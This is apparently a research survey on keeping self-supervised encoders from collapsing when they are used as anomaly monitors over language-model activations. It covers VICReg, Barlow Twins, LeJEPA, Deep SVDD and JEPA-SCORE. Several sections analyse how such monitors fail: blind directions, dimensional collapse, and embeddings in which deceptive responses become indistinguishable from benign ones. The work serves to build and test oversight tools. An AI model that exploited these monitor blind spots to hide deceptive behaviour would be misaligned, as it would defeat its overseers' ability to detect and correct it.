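SimSiam applies the stop-gradient to each view in turn. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, use a second picture to choose which view gets it. They embed two views of each picture and find the closest of the four pairs that combine a view of one picture with a view of the other. Each embedding in that pair then moves towards the other view of its own picture, while the stop-gradient holds the remaining two in place. This tends to separate the closest embeddings of different pictures, although no term in the loss pushes them apart.

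Lee and Lee's guided stop-gradient, which uses information from other inputs to choose the side where gradients are stopped, improved SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.9% to 69.4%, and BYOL's from 69.9% to 71.1%. When Lee and Lee removed the predictor, the original systems collapsed on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the guided versions did not. A predictor is therefore not necessary if the side is chosen this way, though accuracy was still higher with one.

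They also reversed the rule, so that the two closest embeddings stayed in place and the others moved. On CIFAR-10, SimSiam then collapsed to 10% accuracy, but BYOL, which differed only in using an averaged target, did not. Chen and He had found that an averaged target is unnecessary under ordinary conditions. This result suggests that one can still help when training is close to collapse.

A monitor could apply the guided rule to pairs of benign inputs. However, many pairs in a narrow benign set would be nearly identical, and pushing them apart might make the encoder emphasise trivial differences such as wording. Nobody has tested this on activations.

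### A null result in a language model

Sengupta fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to translate English descriptions into regular expressions, adding a BYOL-style loss on the model's activations to the usual next-token loss. The added loss trained the model to predict the average activation over one half of each response from the average over the other half. It used a predictor, a stop-gradient and a moving-average target with τ = 0.996.

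On the harder of two datasets, 51.27% of answers were exactly correct with the extra loss and 50.67% without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs (p = 0.64). On the easier dataset, the figure was 88.93% with or without the loss. Each figure is an average of three runs, which is too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 2.5 percentage points.

The null result is weak evidence about collapse or anomaly detection, because it concerns translation accuracy. Sengupta also measured the geometry of the activations in trained models, such as how sharply their path bends from token to token, but did not test whether they could be used to detect anomalies. The experiment also changed the language model itself, under a next-token loss that strongly favored informative activations. A monitor reads a frozen model and may have no additional loss to keep its encoder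 from collapsing.

Sengupta did account for the risk of collapse when designing other losses. In the masked-block version, Sengupta froze the network that produced the targets at random weights, because a trainable one could have reached zero loss by outputting zero for everything.

### How narrow benign data change the outcome

A monitor's developer could meet several of the theory's assumptions by using a linear encoder and predictor without biases, subtracting the benign mean, and creating views by adding independent noise to each activation. The theory also assumes that activations have equal variance in every direction, which is harder to arrange because a small benign set has no variance in most directions. Natural views, such as neighbouring tokens, break the assumption about noise because the differences between them depend on the text. For nonlinear networks with biases, the evidence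 for stop-gradients and predictors comes mainly from experiments on large, varied sets of photographs.

Benign data for a monitor may be much less varied, for example if every prompt comes from the same customer-service product. In the one-dimensional case, if the shared part of the views has variance v instead of 1 and the noise variance stays at 0.25, the predictor tends to v/(v + 0.25). This is 0.8 for v = 1 and 0.04 for v = 0.01.

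With the same architecture, starting weights and learning rate, an encoder can work on varied data and collapse on narrow data. If the encoder weight w starts at 0.3 and the predictor weight p starts at 0.5, w² − p² stays at −0.16, so p cannot fall below 0.4. When the data variance v is 1, p rises to 0.8 and w settles near 0.69. When v is 0.01, p falls towards 0.04, but w reaches zero before p gets there.

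Weight decay is also more likely to cause collapse when the data have low variance. The largest η that allows a non-collapsed solution is v²/(4(v + 0.25)), which falls from 0.2 at v = 1 to about 0.0001 at v = 0.01. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the signal, the limit still falls to 0.002. A setting that is harmless for directions with high benign variance can therefore eliminate those with low variance.

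Noise that the developer adds can have the same effect. In the three-coordinate example, the third coordinate of every benign activation is 0. If both views contain independent noise of variance 0.25 in every coordinate, the third coordinate of one view carries no information about the other view. The encoder's weight on it shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.25p², or 0.16 when p is 0.8. A weight that starts at 0.3 falls to about 0.01 by time 20. Training removes the only coordinate that distinguishes the anomalies, even though the first two can keep the embedding from collapsing.

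## Variance and covariance penalties

A stop-gradient and a predictor change how training proceeds, but a constant output still gives the lowest loss. Variance and covariance penalties change the loss so that it is higher for a constant output than for a varied one. They use only the embeddings of benign inputs, so a developer can apply them without examples of misbehaviour.

### The three terms of VICReg

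Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, trained a two-branch image system with no stop-gradient, predictor or averaged target. For a batch of n inputs, let Z and Z′ be the embeddings of the two views, each with d coordinates. The loss is

loss = 25·s + 25·[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′)

**Agreement** is the average squared distance between the two embeddings of the same input:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖²

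**Variance** is a floor on the standard deviation of each coordinate over the batch. A coordinate pays nothing if its standard deviation is at least 1:

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + 0.0001))

**Covariance** is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C. It is zero when no two coordinates are correlated:

c(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ≠ₖ Cⱼₖ²

Bardes and colleagues stress that the floor must apply to the standard deviation, not the variance. Suppose a coordinate equals w times a feature with variance 1. A penalty on the variance, 1 − w², has a slope of −2w, which vanishes as w approaches zero, so the gradient is weakest when the coordinate is closest to collapse. A penalty on the standard deviation, 1 − w, has a slope of −1 throughout. The constant 0.0001 in the formula flattens the slope very close to zero, but at w = 0.01 it is still −0.71.

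### What a constant and a copied feature cost

A constant encoder's outputs agree perfectly and have no covariance, so s and c are zero. Each coordinate has a regularised standard deviation of √0.0001 = 0.01, which gives v = 0.99 for each branch. The loss is 25 × 1.98 = 49.5, whereas the agreement term alone would give 0.

Without the covariance term, an encoder can reach a loss of 0 by finding one feature on which the two views agree exactly, scaling it to a standard deviation of 1, and copying it into every coordinate. Every coordinate then meets the floor, but the embedding fills only one of its d dimensions. With the covariance term, the loss for this encoder is 2(d − 1), because each of the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix equals 1. Bardes and colleagues used d = 8,192, which gives a loss of 16,382.

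The encoder can lower that figure without learning a second feature. If it shrinks the copies to a standard deviation of about 0.09, the covariance term almost disappears and the total falls to about 46.5, slightly below the total for a constant output. Both shrinking and decorrelation therefore reduce the covariance penalty, and only the variance floor penalizes shrinking.

Bardes and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the learned representations. Without the variance term, the outputs collapsed, whether or not the covariance term was present. Agreement plus the variance floor gave 57.5%, and all three terms gave 68.6%. The results also depended on the weights of the three terms. The system collapsed when all three were 1, but reached 68.1% with weights of 5, 5 and 1.

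The variance floor also helped methods that normally prevent collapse in other ways. When Bardes and colleagues added it to SimSiam without batch normalisation, the result rose from 35.1% to 67.3%. SimSiam without normalisation or a predictor collapsed, but it reached 56.8% with the variance floor and 66.1% with the covariance penalty as well. BYOL, which did not collapse, improved from 69.3% to 70.2% with the floor. Bardes and colleagues suggest that BYOL and SimSiam may lose variance very slowly even when training looks healthy.

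### Why embeddings lose dimensions

Dimensional collapse has a simple cause in this loss. Suppose both views contain a feature with variance v, plus independent noise with variance n. To meet the floor, the encoder has to divide by √(v + n), and the average squared disagreement between the views is then

2n / (v + n)

With n = 0.25, this is 0.4 for a strong feature with v = 1 and 1.92 for a weak one with v = 0.01. Using the strong feature again for a second coordinate therefore gives a lower loss than using the weak one, unless the covariance penalty is large enough to offset the difference.

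Jing and colleagues studied dimensional collapse in SimCLR and found a related mechanism in linear networks. Training shrinks the encoder's weights along directions where the distortions vary more than the data. They also found a second mechanism that doesn't require strong distortions. In a network with several linear layers, large singular values grow faster than small ones, so weak directions become relatively weaker.

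The covariance penalty is soft, so an encoder with correlated outputs can have a lower total loss than one with uncorrelated outputs. We can show this in the three-coordinate example by adding noise of variance 0.25 to every coordinate of both views and training a linear encoder with three outputs. (These figures follow the published code, which also divides the agreement term by d.) An encoder that gives each output its own coordinate has a loss of about 19.2, because the third output contains only noise. An encoder that builds all three outputs from a and b, pointing 120 degrees apart in their plane, has a loss of 11. VICReg's weights therefore favour the two-dimensional embedding, which drops the coordinate that distinguishes the anomalies. Raising the covariance weight from 1 to 10 gives the first encoder the lower loss.

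### Barlow Twins

VICReg took its covariance term from Barlow Twins, an image system that Zbontar and colleagues published in 2021. Barlow Twins first standardises each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch. It then computes R, the matrix of correlations between the coordinates of one branch and those of the other, and pushes R towards the identity matrix:

loss = Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + κ Σⱼ≠ₖ Rⱼₖ²

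The first sum penalises disagreement between views, and the second penalises redundancy with a weight κ. If all d outputs are perfect copies of one feature, every entry of R equals 1 and the loss is κ·d(d − 1). If the outputs are constant, they have no correlation with anything and the loss is d.

Standardising the embeddings means the loss neither rewards nor penalises shrinking, so an encoder that outputs 0.001a has the same loss as one that outputs a. Bardes and colleagues point out that the raw embeddings can shrink until they are constant to numerical precision, and that Barlow Twins relies on a small constant in the denominator to keep the division stable. A monitor that scores raw embeddings in a 16-bit format could lose its signal this way, so it should score the standardised ones.

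VICReg and Barlow Twins both reached 73.2% on ImageNet after full training. Giving the branches separate weights lowered VICReg's accuracy from 68.6% to 66.5% and Barlow Twins' further, from 68.7% to 64.2%. A monitor that compares activations from two different layers would probably need separate encoders, which favours penalising each branch on its own.

### Log-determinants from a Gaussian likelihood

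The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the volume that the embeddings occupy. It is zero if any dimension has collapsed, so its logarithm is a natural penalty. It already appears in the loss for uniformly scaling flows as the log-determinant of the network's Jacobian. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, derives a version for two-branch systems by joining the embeddings of both views into one vector z and fitting a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance C. The negative log-likelihood, averaged over the batch and without constants, is

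average of ½ zᵀC⁻¹z + ½ ln |C|

If C is the covariance of the same batch, the first term equals half the number of coordinates whatever the embeddings are, so it doesn't penalise embeddings that stray too far. That leaves only the second term, which penalises volume and therefore falls as the embeddings collapse. For a single coordinate with standard deviation σ, this term equals ln σ, so each halving of the embedding lowers the loss by 0.69. Huang calls this the "Mahalanobis Trace Trap". Treating C as a separate trainable matrix restores the first term's gradient, but the network can still shrink the embeddings and C together.

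Huang proposes reversing the sign and minimising −½ ln |C|, which gives both a constant encoder and a copied feature infinite loss. The reversed term doesn't make the two views agree, so the system needs a separate term for that. If C is the joint covariance of both views, perfect agreement makes it singular, and the penalty drives the views apart. Applying the reversed term to each view's covariance separately avoids this.

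Huang criticises VICReg's floor because the network can stop spreading its embeddings once it reaches the minimum. The log-determinant keeps rewarding greater spread, but along any direction where the views agree exactly, the encoder can expand without limit and the loss keeps falling. Scaling every embedding to a fixed length prevents this but discards the length, which could be a sign of an anomaly.

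### Matching a Gaussian in LeJEPA

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, specify the whole distribution of the embeddings. Their target is an isotropic Gaussian, which has mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Comparing distributions in many dimensions is hard, so their penalty, SIGReg, compares one-dimensional projections:

1. Draw random unit vectors a.
2. Project every embedding in the batch onto each vector, which gives one number per input.
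3. Compute φ(t), the average of exp(i·t·a·z) over the batch. This function determines the distribution of the projections.
4. Measure its distance from e^(−t²/2), the same function for a standard Gaussian:

penalty = average over a of ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt

Here w(t) is a weighting that keeps the integral finite. If every projection is a standard Gaussian, so is the full distribution. A constant encoder fails the test because |φ(t)| = 1 for every t. An encoder that copies a feature also fails, because its projections are too wide along some vectors and too narrow along others.

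Gaussian matching also rules out a form of redundancy that does not show up in covariances. Let θ be a random angle and let coordinate k of the embedding be √2·cos(kθ). Every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero and no singular values collapse. But θ alone determines the entire embedding, so the points lie on a curve and cannot follow a Gaussian distribution in several dimensions.

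LeJEPA needs no stop-gradient or averaged target. A large image network trained with it on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy with a linear classifier. Balestriero and LeCun also found that the training loss tracked this accuracy closely enough to help choose between models, whereas the losses in BYOL and SimSiam are not safe to use this way.

They argue for the Gaussian because a developer does not know the later task. They prove that, for any embedding that varies more in some directions than others, there is a task on which a regularised linear classifier would have a higher bias than with equal variances. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, reply that this is a worst-case argument and that natural tasks have structure. The worst case matters more for a monitor, because its developer cannot say where misbehaviour will appear. But the proof concerns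 tasks on the training distribution, and anomalies by definition lie outside it.

Das and Chaudhari also show that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They generated batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates, confined them to a subspace, and adjusted them to minimise the penalty. SIGReg's statistical test accepted every batch that filled only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that filled only 32. These batches were constructed as a worst case, but embeddings from ordinary LeJEPA training also had an effective dimension well below their number of coordinates.

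The reason lies in how much the variance of a projection changes from one random vector to another. If r of the d dimensions share all the variance equally, this quantity is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

A batch of n embeddings adds sampling error of about 2/n. For d = 64 and r = 48, the signal is 0.010, and the sampling error is 0.008 at n = 256 but 0.002 at n = 1,024. Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg did reject these embeddings at the larger batch size. Using more projection vectors did not help, because every projection uses the same batch.

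A proposed angular penalty compares the angles between pairs of embeddings with those expected from a Gaussian. It rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg accepted, and it is far more sensitive to duplicates. One repeated image in a batch of 256 raised SIGReg by 0.8% and multiplied the angular penalty by 6.2. This sensitivity could be a drawback for a monitor trained on templated prompts, where many benign activations are nearly identical.

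| Penalty | Constant encoder | One feature copied d times | What the penalty still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance floor alone | 49.5 | 0 | Fully redundant coordinates |
| VICReg | 49.5 | 2(d − 1) | Nonlinear redundancy, such as cosines of one angle |
| Barlow Twins | d | κ·d(d − 1) | Any overall scale, and nonlinear redundancy |
| Reversed log-determinant | Infinite | Infinite | Unlimited growth, and nonlinear redundancy |
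| LeJEPA's SIGReg | Above zero | Above zero | Missing dimensions when batches are small |

The costs assume VICReg's weights and perfect agreement between the views, and the rows use different scales.

### Batch size and embedding dimension

Sampling error affects VICReg too. Even if the coordinates are truly independent with variance 1, their measured covariances in a batch of n Gaussian embeddings are not exactly zero. Each has a variance of 1/(n − 1), so the expected covariance penalty for each branch is

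(d − 1) / (n − 1)

With embedding dimension d = 8,192 and batch size n = 2,048, the default in *VICReg*, a perfectly decorrelated encoder has a penalty of about 4 per branch. With n = 128, the penalty is 64.5 per branch, or 129 in total, which exceeds the total of 49.5 for a constant encoder. The encoder can reduce this penalty by shrinking its standard deviations below the floor.

In practice, batch size had little effect on accuracy for images. Bardes and colleagues measured 67.3% at a batch size of 128, 68.6% at 2,048 and 67.8% at 4,096, after retuning the learning rate. Accuracy depended much more on embedding dimension, rising from 55.9% with 256 coordinates to 68.6% with 8,192.

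VICReg applies its penalties to the output of an expander, a network placed after the encoder and discarded after training. The classifier uses the encoder's 2,048-coordinate output. If the encoder's output were constant, the expander's would be too, so the penalties still prevent constant collapse. But a nonlinear expander can turn a few features into thousands of uncorrelated coordinates, as the cosine example shows, so the encoder's output can still vary in only a few directions. A developer who discards the expander should therefore check the singular values of the embedding that the monitor scores.

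Embeddings should be small when the benign set is small. Two hundred examples can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so the covariance matrix of a larger embedding has a log-determinant of minus infinity for any encoder. With 32 coordinates and a batch of 200, sampling error is expected to add only 0.16 per branch to VICReg's covariance penalty.

### Compactness and the variance floor

Deep SVDD rewards embeddings for lying close to a centre, which is the opposite of what a variance floor demands. Its average loss, without weight decay, splits into two parts:

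average of ‖f(x) − c‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² + ‖mean embedding − c‖²

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j. If a strict floor keeps every σⱼ at or above γ, the lowest possible value is dγ², when every σⱼ equals γ and the mean equals c. Any encoder can reach that value by rescaling and shifting its outputs, provided each one varies at all. The loss then gives no reason to prefer one feature over another.

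Lowering the variance floor does not help, because it rescales the embedding without changing the ranking of distances from c. The floor therefore needs a second task, such as predicting one view from another, to determine which features the encoder learns.

### Noise and variance penalties in Deep SVDD

Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, tried to prevent Deep SVDD from collapsing in networks with bias terms. They started from an image network pretrained on other data and tested two penalties separately.

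The first adds a linear layer that predicts random binary labels from the embedding, with new labels drawn at every step. This is meant to keep inputs apart in the embedding by training the network to separate them along random boundaries. However, random labels can't be predicted, so the best output is always a probability of one half, which gives an expected loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A constant embedding can achieve the same loss, so this term does not penalize collapse, though the noise may disturb training as it moves toward collapse.

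The second penalises low variance within a batch:

penalty = max(0, threshold − average variance of the coordinates)

This constraint is weaker than VICReg's in three ways. First, it applies to the average variance over coordinates, so a 512-coordinate embedding can meet a threshold of 0.1 with one coordinate at a variance of 51.2 and the other 511 constant. Second, it uses the variance rather than the standard deviation, and the variance's gradient vanishes near collapse. Third, Chong and colleagues divide the threshold by 10 every three epochs, so it falls from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁰ by the end of a 30-epoch run.

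They also set the penalty's weight during training to a running average of half the ratio of the Deep SVDD loss to the penalty. Once this average settles, the weighted penalty is about half the Deep SVDD loss. As the embeddings approach c, that loss and the penalty's weight both tend to zero, so a constant output again goes unpenalized.

The detectors were tested on images with random coloured strokes drawn across them, and on CIFAR-10 with one class treated as normal. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs.

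| Detector | VOC2012, strokes | WikiArt, strokes | CIFAR-10, strokes | CIFAR-10, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD without biases | 0.702 | 0.840 | 0.857 | 0.679 |
| With biases, no penalty | 0.765 | 0.834 | 0.851 | 0.677 |
| With biases and random labels | 0.788 | 0.842 | 0.913 | 0.686 |
| With biases and variance penalty | 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.860 | 0.676 |

Random labels gave modest gains on all four tests. The variance penalty gave the best result on VOC2012 and the worst on WikiArt. Biases without any penalty did little harm, probably because the learning rate was low and each run kept the model from its best epoch. Chong and colleagues chose that epoch using validation data that included anomalies, which a developer with only benign data could not do.

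At learning rates 10 and 100 times higher, every version, including those with penalties, collapsed to a single point. In preliminary tests, a fixed variance threshold prevented this, but it could "severely hinder feature learning", so Chong and colleagues let the threshold decay. Their observation agrees with the calculation above, in which a strictly enforced minimum variance removes most of the training signal from the Deep SVDD loss.

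### Penalties across patches in industrial inspection

*Embedding Predictive Adaptation and Refinement for Multi-Modal Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Bang and Kim, 2026) avoids the conflict by separating training from scoring. Its detector inspects manufactured objects using colour images and 3D scans, each divided into patches. Training adapts pretrained encoders to normal objects by predicting the embeddings of hidden patches from the visible ones. The detector then stores a sample of normal patch embeddings and scores a new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. For this score to work, normal patches must have close neighbours, but they do not have to gather around a single point.

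The adaptation stage adds VICReg's three terms to the prediction loss. Cho and colleagues compute variances across the patches within one object, because the detector scores patches individually. Ordinary VICReg would average the patches of each object and compute variances across objects. Before a final refinement step, the AUROC for recognising defective objects on MVTec 3D-AD was 0.981 with the within-object version and 0.976 with the ordinary one.

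With the refinement step included, they compared the effect of the penalties on detection and on the colour embeddings:

| Penalties | AUROC | Variance of colour embeddings | Covariance of colour embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | 0.553 | 0.071 |
| Covariance only | 0.871 | 0.221 | 0.013 |
| Agreement, variance and covariance | 0.984 | 0.440 | 0.044 |

The detector worked well without any penalty, so the penalties were not its only protection against collapse. It also used a stop-gradient, an averaged target and pretrained weights. The covariance penalty on its own more than halved the variance and clearly did harm, which is consistent with the example of the shrinking copied feature. The full set reduced redundancy with a much smaller loss of variance. Part of its advantage over the middle row may come from the agreement term, which that row also lacks.

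Two further details limit what a monitor's developer can infer. Cho and colleagues tuned the settings for each type of object on synthetic anomalies, so the method did not rely on normal data alone. The large gains from adapting the encoder also came on data where the frozen features were poor. On MVTec AD, which has only colour images, adapting it raised the AUROC only from 0.990 to 0.991.

For a language model, the tokens of a response would correspond to patches. Penalties computed only within a response would allow a new degenerate solution, in which the encoder outputs a different vector for each position and ignores everything else. The embeddings would vary across tokens, and a predictor that receives the position could match them exactly. All responses of the same length, including deceptive ones, would then have identical embeddings. Computing the variance across responses at each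 position, as well as within each response, would penalize this solution.

### Scoring embeddings that are spread out

With a variance floor, a small distance from the mean no longer implies that an input is normal. If benign embeddings follow a unit-variance isotropic Gaussian with 64 coordinates, their squared distance from the mean averages 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. Most of them therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, with almost none near the mean itself. An anomaly that the encoder maps to the mean would score 0 and look more normal than any benign input.

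A developer can instead use the Mahalanobis distance, with the covariance measured on benign embeddings and the threshold set from benign scores. This distance corrects for the unequal variances and the correlations that remain after training, since VICReg allows standard deviations above 1 and doesn't fully remove correlations. It catches anomalies outside the shell but misses those inside it. The distance to the nearest benign embedding is a better score for anomalies inside the shell.

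The other option, prediction error, shows most directly why dimensional collapse matters. Suppose each coordinate of the embedding holds a feature with variance 1 plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 in each view, rescaled to meet the variance floor. The squared disagreement between the views then averages 0.4 per coordinate on benign inputs. If an anomaly makes the two views unrelated, the average rises to 2. The AUROC is 0.73 with one coordinate and 0.98 with eight coordinates that hold independent features. If the eight coordinates are copies of one another, the AUROC stays at 0.73, even though each coordinate meets the variance floor.

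## What preventing collapse leaves undetected, and how to test for it

A developer who has prevented collapse may expect the embedding to show anomalies. That expectation depends on an argument with two premises:

1. The penalties make the embedding keep the variation found in benign activations.
2. Anomalies differ from benign activations along directions that the embedding keeps.
3. A score computed from the embedding will therefore separate anomalies from benign inputs.

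The first premise is roughly true when training succeeds. The second is about anomalies, which do not appear in the loss, so no penalty on benign embeddings can make it true.

### A varied embedding with a blind direction

In the three-coordinate example, the encoder outputs (a, b) and drops the third coordinate, which is 0 in benign activations and 3 in anomalies. If both views of an activation contain the same a and b, VICReg's loss is zero, because the two views have identical embeddings, each output has a standard deviation of 1 and the covariance between the outputs is zero. The embedding also follows a standard Gaussian distribution, which is the target of LeJEPA's penalty.

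An anomaly's embedding is also (a, b), so every score computed from it, whether a distance, density or prediction error, has an AUROC of 0.5.

The raw activations still contain the difference. The benign third coordinate has no variance, so the ordinary Mahalanobis distance would divide by zero. Adding 0.01 to each variance fixes this, and the squared distance becomes

a²/1.01 + b²/1.01 + x₃²/0.01

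where x₃ is the third coordinate. It averages about 2 for benign inputs and 902 for anomalies.

The penalties miss the problem because they constrain the encoder only on benign inputs, where x₃ is always 0. Consider a family of encoders that output (a + w·x₃, b). Every value of w gives the same embeddings on benign data, and so the same loss. But the squared distance from the origin has an AUROC of

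1 − ½ e^(−9w²/4)

The AUROC is 0.5 at w = 0, 0.51 at w = 0.1 and 0.95 at w = 1. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, initial weights typically have a standard deviation of about 1/64. Training would raise the weights on a and b to 1 and leave w near its initial value, where the AUROC is about 0.5003. If the views contained independent noise in the third coordinate, training would make w even smaller.

A wider embedding does not solve the problem. A third output equal to (a² − b²)/2 has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with a and b. It therefore satisfies VICReg's variance and covariance penalties, even though it does not depend on x₃.

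How often the second premise fails depends on where real anomalies lie. Min and colleagues found the most informative ones in dimensions where clean activations vary little, which an encoder can most easily drop. By contrast, *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026) argues that in models that process both images and text, low-variance channels carry irrelevant noise and anomalies disturb the active, high-variance channels. If that were also true of deception in language models, the second premise would usually hold, but a developer cannot determine this from benign data.

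### The argument that the encoder learns the data density

In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reason to expect more from anti-collapse training. They argue that joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), their name for systems that predict one view's embedding from another's while keeping the embeddings diverse, must learn how densely the training data fill each region of the input space. A low density would then mark an input as anomalous, even if the score's designer had not anticipated that kind of anomaly.

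The reasoning has three steps:

1. A Gaussian vector with many coordinates has an almost constant length, so Gaussian embeddings are spread almost evenly over a sphere.
2. To spread the data evenly, the encoder must stretch crowded regions of the input space and stretch sparse regions less.
3. The singular values σₖ of the encoder's Jacobian J(x) measure how much it stretches the space around x, so their product should be proportional to the data density at x.

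Balestriero and colleagues call the logarithm of this product the JEPA-SCORE:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σₖ ln σₖ(J(x))

Suppose the data form a tight cluster and a loose one, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 in every direction, and the encoder gives each cluster a standard deviation of 1. The encoder multiplies distances in the tight cluster by 10, so each direction there adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the JEPA-SCORE, while each direction in the loose cluster adds 0. An anomaly detector would flag inputs with a low score.

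The theorem assumes that the embeddings are Gaussian, that they have many coordinates and that training has minimised the loss. When several inputs share an embedding, as they do along a blind direction, Balestriero and colleagues prove only that the encoder learns the density up to a rescaling among those inputs. In the example, the benign activation (a, b, 0) and the anomaly (a, b, 3) both lie on the line of inputs with embedding (a, b), so the theorem does not determine which is more probable.

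The encoder's Jacobian does not distinguish them either. Both of its singular values are 1 at every point, so the JEPA-SCORE is 0 for every input and its AUROC is 0.5. Any linear encoder has this problem, even one that keeps the third coordinate, because its Jacobian is the same everywhere. A nonlinear encoder can give anomalies a different score, but the theorem does not cover its behavior away from the training data.

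Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) also prove, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, that agreement between views plus Gaussian regularisation recovers the hidden variables behind the data, up to a linear transformation, in a broad class of settings where those variables change by stationary steps with added noise. This supports the first premise. The hidden variables of the benign data in the example are a and b, and the blind encoder recovers both exactly.

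### JEPA-SCORE in experiments

Balestriero and colleagues compared the JEPA-SCORE with the true log-density on artificial data from mixtures of Gaussians. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 across inputs of 64 to 512 dimensions and samples of 512 to 4,096 points. They then used large pretrained image models to score 5,000 images from each of several datasets. Handwritten digits and photographs of galaxies tended to score lower than ImageNet photographs, especially with models trained on more data. For this comparison, they report distributions of scores but no AUROC or detection rate.

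In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found that density estimates of this kind largely track how simple an image is. They ranked CIFAR-10 photographs by a Jacobian-based density from I-JEPA, one of the models that Balestriero and colleagues used. The ranking correlated at 0.58 with simplicity, measured by how small the image's compressed file is. For DINOv2, another of those models, the pattern was absent on CIFAR-10 but present on ImageNet, whose images are closer in resolution to DINOv2's training data.

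The training data had little influence on some rankings. Lu and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on a single complicated image. Its ranking of unseen photographs correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with that of a Glow model trained on the whole dataset, and both models ranked simple images first. Simplicity cannot be the only influence on JEPA-SCORE, since handwritten digits are simple and scored low. But a monitor biased towards simple inputs could rate a simple anomaly as more normal than a complicated benign input. Lu and colleagues describe a similar effect in text, where language models assign high probability to repetitive strings.

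A pretrained encoder also measures rarity relative to its own training data. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) used DINOv2 to find the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest JEPA-SCORE. Birds made up 60% of them and planes 24%. These included many ostriches and stealth aircraft, which Park and Um suggest are under-represented in web images. A monitor's developer would need an encoder trained on the benign activations.

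The closest thing to a labelled detection test comes from biology. In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) trained a small encoder with LeJEPA's penalty on the gene activity of individual blood cells. Between 1% and 10% of the cells had been exposed to a signalling protein, but the encoder did not receive this label. They compared JEPA-SCORE with seven standard anomaly scores on four combinations of protein and cell type. In the three combinations with an established biological response, JEPA-SCORE had the highest AUROC whenever exposed cells made up more than 1% of the data.

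Two other scores computed from the same embedding, the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour density, had AUROCs below 0.5 on those three combinations. Exposed cells therefore tended to lie closer to the mean, or to have closer neighbours, than unexposed ones. When Karin and colleagues replaced LeJEPA's penalty with VICReg, the AUROC of JEPA-SCORE fell by 0.03 on average for one of the two proteins.

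These results are good evidence that a Jacobian can reveal rare examples within the training distribution, but weaker evidence that it would work in a one-class monitor, because the encoder had trained on the exposed cells. Karin and colleagues leave open how the score behaves on cells outside the training data. They also observe that predicting one view from another mainly constrains the encoder along the directions in which the views differ, and does not fully determine its sensitivity to other changes.

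*Machine Learning* (2025) points out that even an exact density would not settle what counts as an anomaly. Density depends on the choice of coordinates. If a developer replaces a continuous measurement with its percentile among benign inputs, no information is lost, but the benign density becomes uniform from 0 to 100, so values in that range can no longer be ranked by how rare they are.

The compute required is another obstacle. Karin and colleagues estimate that computing the Jacobian for one cell takes roughly 2,000 times more compute with a transformer of over 100 million parameters than with their small network. Park and Um reduce the compute by estimating only the largest singular values, and found that about ten were enough to steer an image generator. A monitor that does the same could miss informative changes if they affect the small singular values.

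### One encoder, several scores

Even when the embedding keeps the right information, the score may not use it. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, tested this on simulated data from a small nuclear reactor. They trained a JEPA encoder only on normal operation, then injected disturbances in temperature readings, heat removal and power. They computed four scores from the same encoder:

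- how far the embedding had drifted,
- the error in predicting one embedding from another,
- the largest such error over several segments of the data,
- the distance to the nearest normal embeddings.

The nearest-neighbour distance gave the best balance between catching disturbances and avoiding false alarms, and was the most consistent across fault types. Grosvenor and colleagues, who call the experiment a sanity check, conclude that the choice of score, reference examples and threshold matters as much as the encoder. Classical detectors also caught many of the disturbances, especially those that directly shifted a measured quantity.

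Nearest-neighbour scoring worked best on the reactor data but did worse than chance on the blood cells. The blood-cell anomalies were in the training data, so they could be one another's neighbours, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, how well a score works in one field is a poor guide to how well it will work in another.

The same project also compared ways of preventing collapse in models that predict close approaches between satellites. Training with an averaged target often collapsed, while training with LeJEPA's penalty was generally stable. However, the model with the best predictions was trained with an averaged target. Grosvenor and colleagues still recommend the penalty for its reliability, but the result shows that the method least likely to collapse does not always produce the most useful embedding.

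Different scores can also detect different anomalies. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a robot monitor with two signals. One comes from the embedding and reflects the robot's behaviour over a longer period. It was better at detecting gradual problems such as a weakening motor. The other, the error in predicting the robot's next movements, was better at detecting sudden events such as a collision. The monitor raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold, so setting each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate can produce a total rate of up to 2%.

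### Features learned from benign data

Sparse autoencoders are another way to build an embedding. They represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers use them to look for interpretable concepts inside language models. A monitor could check whether an input activates unusual features.

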